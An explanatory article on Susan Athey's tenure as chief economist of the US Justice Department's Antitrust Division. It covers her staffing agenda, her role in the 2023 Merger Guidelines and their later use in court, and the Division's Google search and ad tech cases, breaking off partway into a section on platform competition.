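# Susan Athey as chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, 2022–2024

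## Her appointment, the job and her departure

Susan Athey is an American economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business. From June 2022 until the summer of 2024 she was chief economist of the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Justice Department that enforces federal competition law. She worked under Jonathan Kanter, President Biden's Assistant Attorney General for antitrust. She led the Justice Department's side of the work on new Merger Guidelines, spoke often about the economics of digital platforms, and helped bring technologists and data specialists into a group made up mostly of economists. The Division was also suing Google at the time, but she probably had to stay out of those cases, so it is worth distinguishing her work from the Division's.

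### The law the Division enforces

The Division brings civil and criminal cases and shares merger review with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency. It cannot block a merger itself. If its lawyers think a deal is illegal and the companies will not drop or change it, the Division has to sue to stop it, and a judge decides.

Two statutes matter most here. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend toward a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary conduct, which roughly means shutting rivals out instead of beating them with a better or cheaper product. Having a monopoly is legal in itself. In Antitrust Magazine's *Conversation About 2023 DOJ/FTC Merger Guidelines* (2024), a panel discussion, Athey said from an economist's perspective that a Sherman Act case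 can involve weighing harms against benefits to find the net effect, while the Clayton Act is preventive and so concerns probabilities. Section 7 cases are usually about mergers that have not happened yet, and the word "may" lets a court act on a forecast of their effects.

Economists use two ideas in both kinds of case. One is market power, a firm's ability to set worse terms than competition would allow. The textbook example is higher prices, but on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't* (2023), Athey gave the example of a local service provider that never turns up on time, keeps its customers on hold and is hard to leave. Employers can also have market power over wages.

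The relevant market is the group of products and the geographic area within which a court judges the effect on competition. Athey used cars to explain it. Toyota and Hyundai may compete in a way that Mercedes and Hyundai do not, so a merger of two makers of economy cars could look harmless in a market for all cars but worrying in a market for economy cars. Harm is easier to show in a narrow market, and the two sides in a merger trial fight hard over how to define it.

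### What the chief economist does

The chief economist advises on these questions but does not decide them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leadership* page in May 2024, the Assistant Attorney General, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, supervises the Division, and six deputies help supervise cases and advise on decisions. The page listed Athey only as Chief Economist, whereas Aviv Nevo, who had held the Division's top economics job under an earlier administration, had the formal rank of Deputy Assistant Attorney General.

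By early 2023 Nevo was running the FTC's Bureau of Economics, and he joined Athey on a panel at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. "We know we're not the decision maker," he said of agency economists. They present their analysis to the commissioners at the FTC or to the Assistant Attorney General at the Division, and they want to know that somebody heard it.

The chief economist, a principal economist and career managers lead a permanent staff of civil servants below the Assistant Attorney General's office. Prominent academics on leave usually fill the top two posts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Expert Analysis Group* page.

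The staff economists do much more than run regressions. Forman (2024), in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Andrew Forman Delivers Remarks*, listed interviews, document review, comments on deposition outlines and contributions to complaints, and said that the economists sometimes sit with the lawyers at counsel table. In the suit to stop Penguin Random House from buying its rival publisher Simon & Schuster, they turned emails and minutes of editorial meetings into a dataset of how closely the two houses competed. The lawyers used the resulting charts to show a judge how much authors gained from the bidding.

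Disagreement among economists is a routine part of the work. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *About EAG*, Patrick Greenlee, a staff economist for about twenty years, describes one merger investigation in which worried competitors, a worried customer and the merging companies each hired a prominent economist to argue their side. The team debated theories and evidence with all three, then made a recommendation to the Assistant Attorney General. The companies eventually abandoned the deal.

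When Athey arrived, it was an open question whether the leadership listened to its own economists. At the Technology Policy Institute, the moderator, Tom Lenard, raised a common view that the new heads of both agencies gave economics less weight than their predecessors had, as well as reports of low morale and departures among FTC economists. Nevo conceded that his bureau had been through "a rough patch". Athey said that this was her only administration but that, as far as she could tell, the answer for the Division was "definitely no". She said that discussion of a case began with the economics and turned to the law only after everyone understood it. She was describing an office she helped lead, however, and its staff were better placed to judge morale.

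### Athey before the appointment

Athey's first work in economics was related to antitrust. At 17, as a student at Duke University, she worked for the economist Bob Marshall on how to detect bidders who collude at auctions. She earned degrees in economics, mathematics and computer science, then a doctorate at Stanford. In 2007 she won the John Bates Clark Medal, which the American Economic Association gives to a leading economist under 40. She continued to study auctions, including timber auctions, and according to SIEPR's *Susan Athey*, she helped the British Columbia Ministry of Forests design and introduce a pricing system based on them.

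Athey next worked at Microsoft, on the platform that sells advertising next to search results, where an auction sets the price. Stanford HAI's *Technology Economist Susan Athey Adds DOJ Role to Her Multidimensional Career* (2022) dates her time as the company's chief economist to 2008–2013, when it was building its search engine, Bing. Her current biography, Stanford GSB's *Susan Athey*, lists her as "consulting chief economist" for six years, and press reports describe almost a decade of consulting for the company, so the counts may cover different roles. At Microsoft she also saw engineers run thousands of randomized experiments at once, showing different users different versions of a page, at a time when an economist would typically run one a year.

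Most of her later research came out of that experience. Athey worked on combining machine learning, which is good at prediction, with the statistics of cause and effect, which is needed for questions such as how a merger would change prices. One of her projects used shoppers' purchase histories to estimate each person's preferences across many products at once. Economists had traditionally studied one category at a time, such as yogurt, and settled for aggregate estimates. The project is fairly directly relevant to mergers, because the harm from a merger depends a great deal on where customers would otherwise have gone.

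Athey's past work for Microsoft complicated her appointment. Competition Policy International's *Ex-Microsoft Economist Joins DOJ Antitrust Team* noted that she had helped Microsoft in its long antitrust fight against Google. It cited two unnamed people who thought the Department would probably recuse her from its Google and Apple matters.

### Why she took the job

Athey kept her Stanford professorship part-time while she worked at the Division, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Susan C. Athey* profile describes her as on "partial leave". She was also president of the American Economic Association in 2023.

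In April 2023 Tommaso Valletti, an economist who had held the equivalent post in Europe, asked Athey why she had taken the job, given what he guessed was a substantial pay cut. They were speaking at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, whose publication, ProMarket, printed the transcript. Athey said that her Stanford laboratory built digital tools with charities and education companies. She liked working "in the weeds", but felt she was doing one small thing at a time. Economics could also change incentives across a whole economy through regulation, and she thought the Division offered both detailed work and the chance to have that wider effect.

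A single merger decision, she said, can change what people pay for healthcare next year or whether their city keeps its flights. A tougher Division also changes deals that never reach it. A company choosing between two targets may pick the one that raises fewer competition problems if the other means a long and risky review. Her evidence for this was "a lot of reports of people saying" that companies were not proposing such mergers. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it is hard to count the deals that companies decide not to attempt.

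She was also drawn by Biden's executive order on competition, which asked agencies across the government to consider competition in their own rules. Safety regulations, for instance, can keep rivals out of a market without making anyone safer. Athey called the order a once-in-a-generation opportunity. Finally, she wanted to build up the Division's staff, as she had done with teams at Stanford.

### The staff she set out to build

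In January 2023, seven months into the job, she told a conference in Palo Alto that expanding the Division's expertise was one of her first priorities. ION Analytics' *DOJ Antitrust Division is staffing up to match big tech gains* reported her view that chief executives who grew up in data-driven companies now follow analyses that are "far beyond the capability of the attorneys and the law clerks". This put the government at a disadvantage in court, and low salaries and cumbersome hiring made it hard to catch up.

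At the Technology Policy Institute, she compared her role to being dean of a business school. Economics is the core discipline there, but the economists work with people who know much more about finance, marketing, operations research or statistics. She wanted the Division to keep its core of specialists in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, and surround them with other kinds of experts.

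Some of these people were already in place. The principal economist was Ioana Marinescu, a specialist in labor markets and in monopsony, the market power of buyers such as employers. ION Analytics credits the Division's new leadership in general with creating that post, so the credit is not Athey's alone. Her role in hiring technologists is clearer. Stanford GSB's *Susan Athey* (2024), a profile by her own school, credits her with bringing in the Division's first chief technologist, Laura Edelson, and with helping create a technology policy team. Visiting professors and people on loan added knowledge of particular industries and disciplines.

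The last part of the program was computing. Athey said at the Stigler Center that economists used to run their regressions on a desktop machine with a tidy rectangular table of data, but that investigations no longer look like that. If the Division's computers cannot handle more than 100 gigabytes, it has to send the work outside, which leaves its own economists further from the evidence. So she wanted cloud computing, and data engineers to make the data usable. The FTC had the same problem. Nevo said that some of its investigations brought in terabytes of data, and that even loading them was difficult.

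It is unclear how much of this worked. Edelson told Stanford GSB that there were cases the Division "couldn't even start" without technical expertise. This is strong testimony from someone who was there, but she named no case and had an obvious stake in the answer. She had also returned to academia in 2023, before Athey left. In June 2024, about two years after Athey's arrival, Forman said the Division was still building its technology team. He called the whole economists' group understaffed and overworked.

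The group had long been called the Economic Analysis Group. During Athey's tenure, the Division renamed it the Expert Analysis Group, keeping the initials EAG. Forman said the new name better reflected the staff's range of expertise, and Edelson said investigations need expertise besides economics. Apart from the technology team, which Forman said was part of EAG, neither of them described a reorganization.

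Official figures for the group's size differ somewhat. Forman gave around 40 economists with doctorates, plus a dozen statisticians, data scientists and financial analysts. Greenlee and the group's undated web page both give about 50 economists with doctorates. Only Forman's figure has a firm date, so it is the safest to use for the end of Athey's tenure. None of these figures is evidence that the number of economists grew under her.

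### Departure, later work and successors

Athey left between June 3 and July 23, 2024. On June 3, in the same speech, Forman recommended the writing on platforms by "our world class Chief Economist". (The transcript gives only the year, but Pflum and Chugh (2024) give the day in *2024 Hal White Antitrust Conference*.) On July 23, the moderator of the Antitrust Magazine panel introduced her as having recently stepped down. Stanford GSB calls the job a two-year position, and she served about two years, which may fully explain her departure.

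She returned to Stanford, where she helps lead a program on business and beneficial technology at the business school and still directs her laboratory. Her presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in the *American Economic Review* in April 2025, was about economists as designers of digital products with a social purpose. Her current research is mainly on digitization and on combining artificial intelligence with the study of cause and effect.

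She had left open whether she would also work on competition cases for private clients. Kanter had publicly promised not to return to private practice, and in September 2023 Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts *Capitalisn't*, asked Athey to make the same promise. She declined, saying that it is hard to be useful in antitrust without access to companies' facts and data, and that a private plaintiff may sometimes be on the side of competition. She added that she was not sure what she did next would have much to do with competition. Her Stanford biography lists no such work since, though a university biography would not necessarily include it.

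Who led the economists in the months right after Athey left is unclear. In March 2025, a week after the Senate confirmed Gail Slater as Kanter's successor, the law firm Winston & Strawn reported in *Initial Insights Into New Antitrust Division* that Chetan Sanghvi, from the economics consultancy NERA, would take over the group. His title, Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Economic Analysis, restored the job's old rank. By late November 2026, the Justice Department's *EAG Leadership* page listed no chief economist. The most senior person listed was Helen Knudsen, the acting economics director, and two of the group's three sections had no permanent chief.

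## The 2023 Merger Guidelines

The Merger Guidelines explain how the Division and the FTC judge whether a merger is likely to be illegal. They do not bind judges, but courts have often found them persuasive, and companies consult them before choosing a deal. The Division issued the first set in 1968, and revisions have usually followed every ten or fifteen years.

The version Athey worked on came out on December 18, 2023. It replaced the 2010 guidelines on horizontal mergers, which combine direct competitors, and the 2020 guidelines on vertical mergers, which combine a company with its supplier or distributor.

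### Who wrote them

According to a Department of Justice paper, the agencies started their review in January 2022, five months before Athey joined the government. At Antitrust Magazine's panel in July 2024, she said she had spent eighteen months listening to people and reading what they had written, which is the whole period from her arrival to the final text.

Athey counted herself among the drafters. David Lawrence, the Division's policy director, gave her the clearest credit for a specific part when he told the panel that the new Guidelines had far more on platforms than the old ones, "in large part thanks to her expertise". She and Aviv Nevo of the FTC also wrote the main public explanation of the final text.

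In that explanation, published in ProMarket, Athey and Nevo thanked ten people for helping draft the guidelines: Lawrence, Ron Drennan, Tor Winston, Alison Oldale, Ken Merber, Shaoul Sussman, Kelly Signs, Danielle Drory, Rohan Pai and Malika Krishna. Nathan Soderstrom, an FTC lawyer on the 2024 panel, said the team had also gone through every section with staff who specialized in its subject. Apart from the platform material, there is little basis for crediting or blaming Athey for any one passage.

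### From the draft to the final text

The agencies published a draft in July 2023 and received thousands of comments, hundreds of them detailed. The draft had 13 numbered guidelines and the final text has 11.

Some changes were to tone and layout. The first six guidelines in the draft described what mergers "should not" do, which many readers found too prescriptive. In the final text, they describe ways mergers "can violate the law". The draft also put the economic tools in appendices, which some commenters took as a sign that economics now counted for less. Athey and Nevo denied that this was the intention, but the agencies moved the tools into the body of the document.

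Critics also complained that the draft never made clear what it meant by competition. The drafters had removed a statement from the 2010 guidelines that market power was the unifying theme, and a group of prominent economists and other academics objected in a joint letter. The second paragraph of the final text defines competition as "a process of rivalry" that pushes businesses to offer better prices, wages and products, and it ties a loss of competition to market power. Lawrence said the drafters had worked through that paragraph with outside experts "down to the comma".

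The agencies also gave ground on substance:

- They dropped a 30% market share as the trigger for worrying about entrenchment, meaning a merger that protects or extends a dominant position. They now look for evidence of durable market power.
- A trend toward consolidation in an industry became a supporting factor. In the draft it could be grounds for a challenge by itself.
- They removed a rule against counting a merger's benefits if those benefits had contributed to such a trend.
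- They recognized that a vertical merger can remove a double markup, where a supplier and its customer each add a margin to the same product. PYMNTS (2024) listed this among the ways the final text was softer than the draft.

Nearly all of these changes were in the direction the critics wanted. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2024), a leading scholar of antitrust law, called the final version "a vast improvement" and credited the agencies with taking the comments very seriously.

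### Old cases and modern economics

Several economists also disliked how often the draft cited old court cases, and *Brown Shoe* (1962) became the main example. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Brown Shoe, which made about 4% of the country's shoes, for buying Kinney, which made 0.5% and had 1.2% of retail shoe sales. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Most Important Guidelines You Didn't Know About* (2023), the *Capitalisn't* episode about the draft, Luigi Zingales counted eleven direct citations of the case. When he asked Athey to explain why the decision was right, she began her answer with "No."

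She distinguished the law in *Brown Shoe* from its economics. The Supreme Court's reading of the Clayton Act binds lower courts until the Court overrules it, but the analysis of a particular market is a finding of fact, and new facts require new analysis. The Court has decided very few merger cases since the 1970s, so the agencies have to argue "with modern economics and old law". Lawrence made the same argument in a speech during the comment period, calling much of the economics in *Brown Shoe* outdated and some of it "just plain wrong".

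This is a good reason to cite the case, but it doesn't settle how much of the old law the agencies want to revive. Zingales read Athey a passage from the decision about Congress's wish to protect small business and local control, and asked whether that was now a goal of enforcement. She didn't answer yes or no, but pointed out that companies could always show that their merger was good for competition. Hovenkamp called even the final text "excessively nostalgic" and thought it tended to treat empirical questions as questions of law.

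Lawyers mostly cite *Brown Shoe* when they argue about the relevant market. The Court used "practical indicia", ordinary signs that products belong in the same market, such as their characteristics and uses. Athey said this approach often produces broad markets, which help the merging companies. Economists prefer the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably make its terms slightly worse for a lasting period.

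In a hypothetical case, economy cars sell for $20,000 and cost $16,000 to make. If one firm owned every economy brand and raised the price by 5%, to $21,000, its profit per car would rise from $4,000 to $5,000. It would earn more overall if it kept more than 80% of its sales. So if fewer than a fifth of buyers would switch to larger cars or decide not to buy, economy cars are a market of their own.

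The 2023 version of the test explicitly covers worse terms of any kind as well as higher prices. Lawrence's example was a doctor's office that starts selling its patients' medical information. Bruce Hoffman, a lawyer who had run the FTC's Bureau of Competition, replied that specialists had always understood the test this way. Lawrence agreed, but said opposing lawyers in his cases had more than once told a judge that only price counted.

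The agencies can also avoid part of this dispute over market definition. Under Guideline 2, they can show that two companies compete hard against each other and that the merger would end that competition. This argument depends little on market shares, so the agencies can use a broad market.

Under any of the guidelines, the agencies first present a prima facie case, which means enough evidence to infer that the merger may harm competition. The companies can then rebut it, for example by proving that the merger will cut costs and that customers will benefit. Athey thought the companies should bear the burden of rebuttal, since they know most about their own plans. She also thought that many critics of the draft guidelines had overlooked the rebuttal stage.

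Martha Samuelson, who runs the consultancy Analysis Group, complained to Athey, Lawrence and Drennan that the defenses came much too late in the draft. She found the meeting constructive but still thought the final text too strict. As she read it, companies could no longer claim a benefit they might in theory achieve without merging, even if in practice they never would. Lawrence agreed that the standard was somewhat higher than in 2010, and said this was because companies now solve so many problems by contract.

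### The concentration test

Guideline 1, the most mechanical part of the document, uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms has an HHI close to zero.

Suppose six firms have market shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 percent. The HHI is 900 + 400 + 225 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,950. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so combining the two smallest adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, for a total of 2,150.

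Under the 2023 Guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. This merger meets both conditions, as would any other merger among these six firms. Under the 2010 version, the HHI had to rise by more than 200, to a level above 2,500, so the same merger would not have been presumed illegal. Meeting the 2010 conditions would take a larger merger, such as the 30% firm buying a 10% firm, which would bring the HHI to 2,550.

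The agencies also added a second route to the presumption, taken from the Supreme Court's 1963 *Philadelphia National Bank* decision. A merger is presumptively illegal if the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100, even if the market is not concentrated.

The agencies had already used the 1,800 threshold from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it after observing that they brought few cases below 2,500. Athey thought this was a poor reason and compared it to raising a speed limit. If the limit is 65 and the police only ticket drivers above 75, raising the limit to 75 means they will only ticket drivers above 80. Soderstrom added that agencies with little money challenge the worst mergers first. A lack of cases in the middle range is therefore weak evidence that those mergers are harmless.

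But it is not evidence that they are harmful either. For that, Lawrence pointed to research on mergers that went ahead, which the magazine summarized in its notes:

- Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman studied 50 mergers in packaged consumer goods. On average, prices rose by 1.5% and quantities sold fell by 2.3%.
- Kwoka pooled earlier studies and found that prices rose after more than 80% of the mergers, with an average change of 5.88% across all of them.
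- Ashenfelter and Hosken looked at five mergers that the government had come close to challenging, and found that most of them raised prices significantly in the short run.
- Nocke and Whinston concluded that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax to protect consumers from price increases.

Hoffman rejected the change as empirically unsupported. He said the data did not show that the agencies had done too little, or that concentration had risen in any way that mattered for antitrust. He referred to research but did not name any studies. The studies on Lawrence's side are fairly good evidence that harmful mergers got through, but only the last of them bears directly on where to set the threshold, and none of the summaries shows that 1,800 is the right number.

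Athey also argued for the lower threshold on the grounds that when only a few firms are left, each can predict how the others will react, and they may all stop competing hard without making an agreement. She said that the change was among the least controversial in the comments and that many centrist economists had asked for it.

### Merger review as risk assessment

Athey thought the most important change was the treatment of merger review as an assessment of risk. She argued that this follows from the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. The 2010 Guidelines had also stressed the words "may be", but she said they did little to explain the implications.

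One advantage, in Athey's view, is that expert witnesses can be more honest about uncertainty. Every economic model leaves things out, and changing the assumptions may cut a predicted price rise from 6% to 3%. In court this can look like a failure. A researcher would say that both results point to harm and that its exact size is uncertain, and Athey wanted expert witnesses to be able to say the same.

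The other advantage concerns harm in the distant future. A dominant company might keep new firms out by buying a business that lets it make switching to a competitor harder. Nobody can say which firms would otherwise have entered. Athey argued that many scenarios can still add up to a reasonable probability of harm, without the need to quantify each one.

As an illustration that is not Athey's, suppose three possible entrants each have an independent 15% chance of becoming a serious rival. The chance that all three fail is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. A merger that shuts out all three would eliminate a substantial chance of competition, even though each entrant would probably have failed.

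The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If all three entrants are relying on the same technology, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of a serious rival falls toward 15%. If the merger removes only one of them, the chance drops from 39% to 28%, a much smaller loss. Anyone using this calculation in court would also have to persuade a judge that the initial 15% estimate is reasonable.

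Samuelson objected that the new guidelines were unfair. She described the 2010 approach as a seesaw, with the evidence for a merger on one side and the evidence against it on the other. She thought the new version weighted the seesaw against mergers, because the agencies seemed to worry more about allowing a bad merger than about blocking a good one. That could mean blocking deals over harms that were "non-zero but also very speculative".

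Lawrence replied that the tilt against mergers came from Congress. The Supreme Court reads "may be" as a reasonable probability, which he said could be less than 51%. In the example above, a 39% chance of losing a serious rival might therefore be enough to stop the merger, whereas without the tilt it would not be. Samuelson answered that the 2010 Guidelines had presumably taken the same statute seriously. Lawrence has the better argument on whether the law is tilted at all, but "reasonable probability" has no number attached, so the statute does not settle how far it tilts.

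### Entrenchment

The risk argument matters most for Guideline 6, on entrenchment, which typically applies when a dominant company buys a small firm before that firm can grow into a rival. Lawrence described three periods for the theory. In the 1960s and 1970s, the agencies attacked entrenchment even when it came from greater efficiency. In the 1980s, they dropped the theory altogether. The 2023 guidelines revive it, but only for mergers that protect a dominant firm by excluding rivals or weakening the pressure on it, a distinction the drafters borrowed from Sherman Act cases.

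Athey told the panel that she did her "very, very best" to draw that distinction. She said the economist Fiona Scott Morton, who had criticized the draft on this point, was satisfied with the final version. Hoffman was not satisfied, because he thought that when a merger might entrench a firm, it would usually also improve the firm's products, so enforcers would often get it wrong. He accepted that buying a young competitor can be harmful, and said such cases depend on what executives wrote about the threat.

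Athey also relied on those documents. She was especially concerned about shifts in technology, such as the move to mobile, when customers are switching products anyway and a newcomer can get a foothold. If managers at a dominant firm write that they had better buy someone "or else we might lose," the agencies can learn a lot about the firm's motives. Samuelson worried that such shifts are much easier to recognize afterward, and that in practice the rule might stop big, successful firms from buying anyone.

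### How much the Guidelines changed

Athey tended to play down the break with the past, at least while the draft was open for comment. Carl Shapiro, an economist who had worked on the 2010 Guidelines, saw "broad skepticism, if not hostility, to mergers" in the draft. Athey called this a misreading but said the drafters had to take responsibility for it. She added that anything they wrote in praise of mergers would turn up in companies' court filings.

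Zingales did not accept this. After the interview, he said Athey was probably playing "the fireman or the firewoman" and that the draft was really a "Copernican change". He meant this partly as praise, since he liked the shift in the burden of proof. But he feared the Guidelines would scare off ordinary companies while well-connected ones went ahead and won in court.

By July 2024, Athey was speaking openly of significant changes. Samuelson said the Division had earlier tended to say that not much had changed. Both Samuelson and Hoffman thought the final guidelines read more like advocacy than previous guidelines did.

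### The Guidelines since 2024

The Guidelines outlasted the administration that wrote them. On February 18, 2025, the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff that they remained in effect. In *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson 2025), he called them "by and large" a restatement of earlier versions and of case law, and warned that businesses and courts would stop relying on guidelines that changed with every election. On the same day, the Division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, kept them in effect "until further notice" in *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Assefi 2025), while allowing that revisions might come later.

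The guidelines were still in use in 2026. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes them as still shaping both agencies' reviews, and there has been no sign of a revision or withdrawal. But the agencies now go to court less often. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counted three new merger challenges between January 2025 and March 2026. Settlements have become more common. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, counted at least 12 by July 2026, compared with four in the last two full fiscal years under Biden.

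Judges have mostly cited the Guidelines for points that were already familiar. When the FTC sued to stop the supermarket chain Kroger from buying Albertsons, the companies argued that the new HHI thresholds were unreasonably low. The judge disagreed and found them in line with historical practice, according to Steptoe's *The New Merger Guidelines*. But that merger was presumptively illegal under the 2010 thresholds too. In *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, Quillian and Nabili (2025) found the same of every agency case up to October 2025 in which a judge cited the new Guidelines in a written opinion. No judge had yet had to decide a case like the six-firm example above.

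Decisions since then have been mixed. In November 2025 the FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics. Baker Botts' *GTCR/Surmodics Win on Divestiture, Share Analysis and Captive Capacity* concludes that companies can defeat the presumption by showing that market shares based on revenue misrepresent future competition. In January 2026 the FTC won a preliminary injunction against the merger of two developers of heart valve devices, Edwards and JenaValve. Neither device had US approval, and the judge declined to rely on a structural presumption. According to A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition*, the judge based the analysis on the 2023 Guidelines and found that the merger would probably reduce the incentive to innovate. This is close to the forward-looking kind of case Athey had in mind,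 although the two rivals were already known.

The 30% presumption has also helped plaintiffs other than the federal agencies. In April 2026 a court halted the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna, which the Justice Department had cleared. Freshfields reported that the judge relied on a combined share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 in the HHI. Again, the case was not close. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar-Tegna Merger Integration* gives HHIs of 3,361 to 7,422 across the 31 local markets where the companies overlapped. Nexstar has appealed.

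The more novel theories have been used much less. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, examined 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies sued to block none of them, though Snyder judged that the new guidelines on entrenchment, platforms and serial acquisitions would have applied to many. More than half of that period fell under the Trump administration, so changed priorities may be part of the explanation. Snyder's own explanation is that these theories describe harms that may happen under certain conditions, and that evidence of those conditions often appears only after the merger. If Snyder is right, this is a serious problem for Athey's risk argument, because a court still needs evidence that the risk is real.

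## The Google cases and the economics of digital platforms

While Athey was chief economist, the Division's biggest cases on digital platforms were two monopoly suits against Google, one over search and the other over advertising technology, or ad tech. The Division won the main claims in both, but Athey probably didn't work on either case.

### The reported recusal

The evidence that she stayed out is fairly thin, since it comes from the two unnamed people who told reporters in 2022 that a recusal was likely. Competition Policy International mentioned that, besides her work for Microsoft, she had been an expert for Epic Games, a game maker that had sued Apple over its App Store. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Microsoft economist joins DOJ antitrust team as it preps anti-Big Tech suits* (2022).

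No official statement since then seems to confirm a recusal or explain what it covered. Any recusal might also have been temporary. In May 2022 the Department barred Kanter from a Google investigation because he had worked for Google's rivals, but by January 2023 he was helping to announce the ad tech suit. Athey could have received a similar clearance, though nothing suggests that she did. Without better evidence, she should get no credit or blame for the Google cases, or for the suit the Division filed against Apple in March 2024.

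Athey had a history as a critic of Google. At the Stigler Center in April 2023, an audience member identified as Barry in ProMarket's transcript recalled a talk she gave in Washington around 2010, when she was working for Microsoft. As he remembered it, she described a company that had a monopoly platform and a monopoly on certain kinds of data, and was free to treat every business and person differently. He called the picture "kind of a hellscape" and asked why enforcers no longer insisted on equal treatment. Athey said that discrimination can lessen competition, and that a merger that makes discrimination easier can be illegal for that reason. She didn't discuss Google or the earlier talk.

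### The search case

The Division filed the search case in October 2020, before Kanter or Athey arrived. Google was paying Apple, phone makers and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. The government argued that these contracts deprived rival search engines of users. Search engines improve using data on what people search for and click on, so a rival with few users struggles to improve and therefore to attract more.

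Michael Whinston of MIT was the government's main economist at the trial in late 2023. He estimated that about half of all US searches went through defaults covered by the contracts. In August 2024, shortly after Athey left, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly.

The remedy was much weaker than the government wanted. The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he refused in September 2025 (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement.

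Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that sued alongside the government want a ban on paying for defaults. Without one, they argue in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google can buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google argues that it competed on the merits and that doing so is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

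The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still fighting in the lower court over how to carry out Mehta's order.

### The ad tech case

When someone opens a news site, software auctions the ad space while the page loads. The publisher manages its space with a program called an ad server, an exchange runs the auction, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google has a major product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords.

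The Division sued Google in January 2023, seven months after Athey started. It argued that Google had tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its ad server for publishers, DFP. Publishers badly needed bids from Google's many advertisers, which came through AdX, and they could get AdX's live bids only if they also used DFP. A rival ad server therefore had little chance, even if it was better. Google also wrote auction rules that favored its own exchange. Under one of them, "Last Look", AdX could see the best competing bid before making its own.

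At the trial in September 2024, the Harvard economist Robin Lee testified for the government that Google had monopoly power in three markets: ad servers for publishers, ad exchanges, and the networks through which advertisers buy space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema agreed about the first two. According to the Department of Justice's proposed judgment, she found that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained both monopolies and had illegally tied the two products together.

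The government lost its claim about the advertisers' side. Myles Younger of U of Digital said in Digiday that this might even help the government, because the case now focused on DFP and AdX and left Google less to bargain with. Some people then thought a breakup was more likely, but in September 2026 Brinkema declined to order a sale of AdX or DFP. She also refused to make Google open up the code for DFP's auction logic (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

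*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the ruling, gives several of Judge Brinkema's reasons for rejecting a breakup. She thought a breakup would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestitures for illegal tying. She also objected that the government had no committed buyer for AdX, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business.

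Google must make DFP work with other exchanges as well as it does with AdX, and AdX must send live bids to other companies' ad servers. AdWords can no longer favor Google's own exchange. These rules are close to the equal treatment that Barry had asked Athey about. They will last six years rather than the fifteen the government wanted.

The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling "a significant victory" and noted that Brinkema had rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim of such a case. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that two judges had found that Google broke the law and yet left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government. The Department has an obvious interest in calling the result a win, and its own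 account shows that Google had volunteered a good part of the relief, including the limits on AdWords. The government lost in both cases on the central question of a breakup.

In mid-September the Department was still considering its options. By October Google was appealing and had asked a New York judge to pause the trial in a related case brought by publishers. The publishers opposed the delay, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

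All of these results are the Division's. Its lawyers worked on the cases under two presidents, and both liability rulings came after Athey had left.

### How a platform can shut out its rivals

Athey's own contribution was to explain how platforms compete. A multi-sided platform connects groups that each value the other's presence, such as buyers and sellers. This produces network effects: the platform becomes more useful as more people join. At the Stigler Center, Athey treated multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms by one customer, as the center of the subject. Small platforms have an incentive to make multi-homing easy, while large, entrenched ones have an incentive to make it hard.

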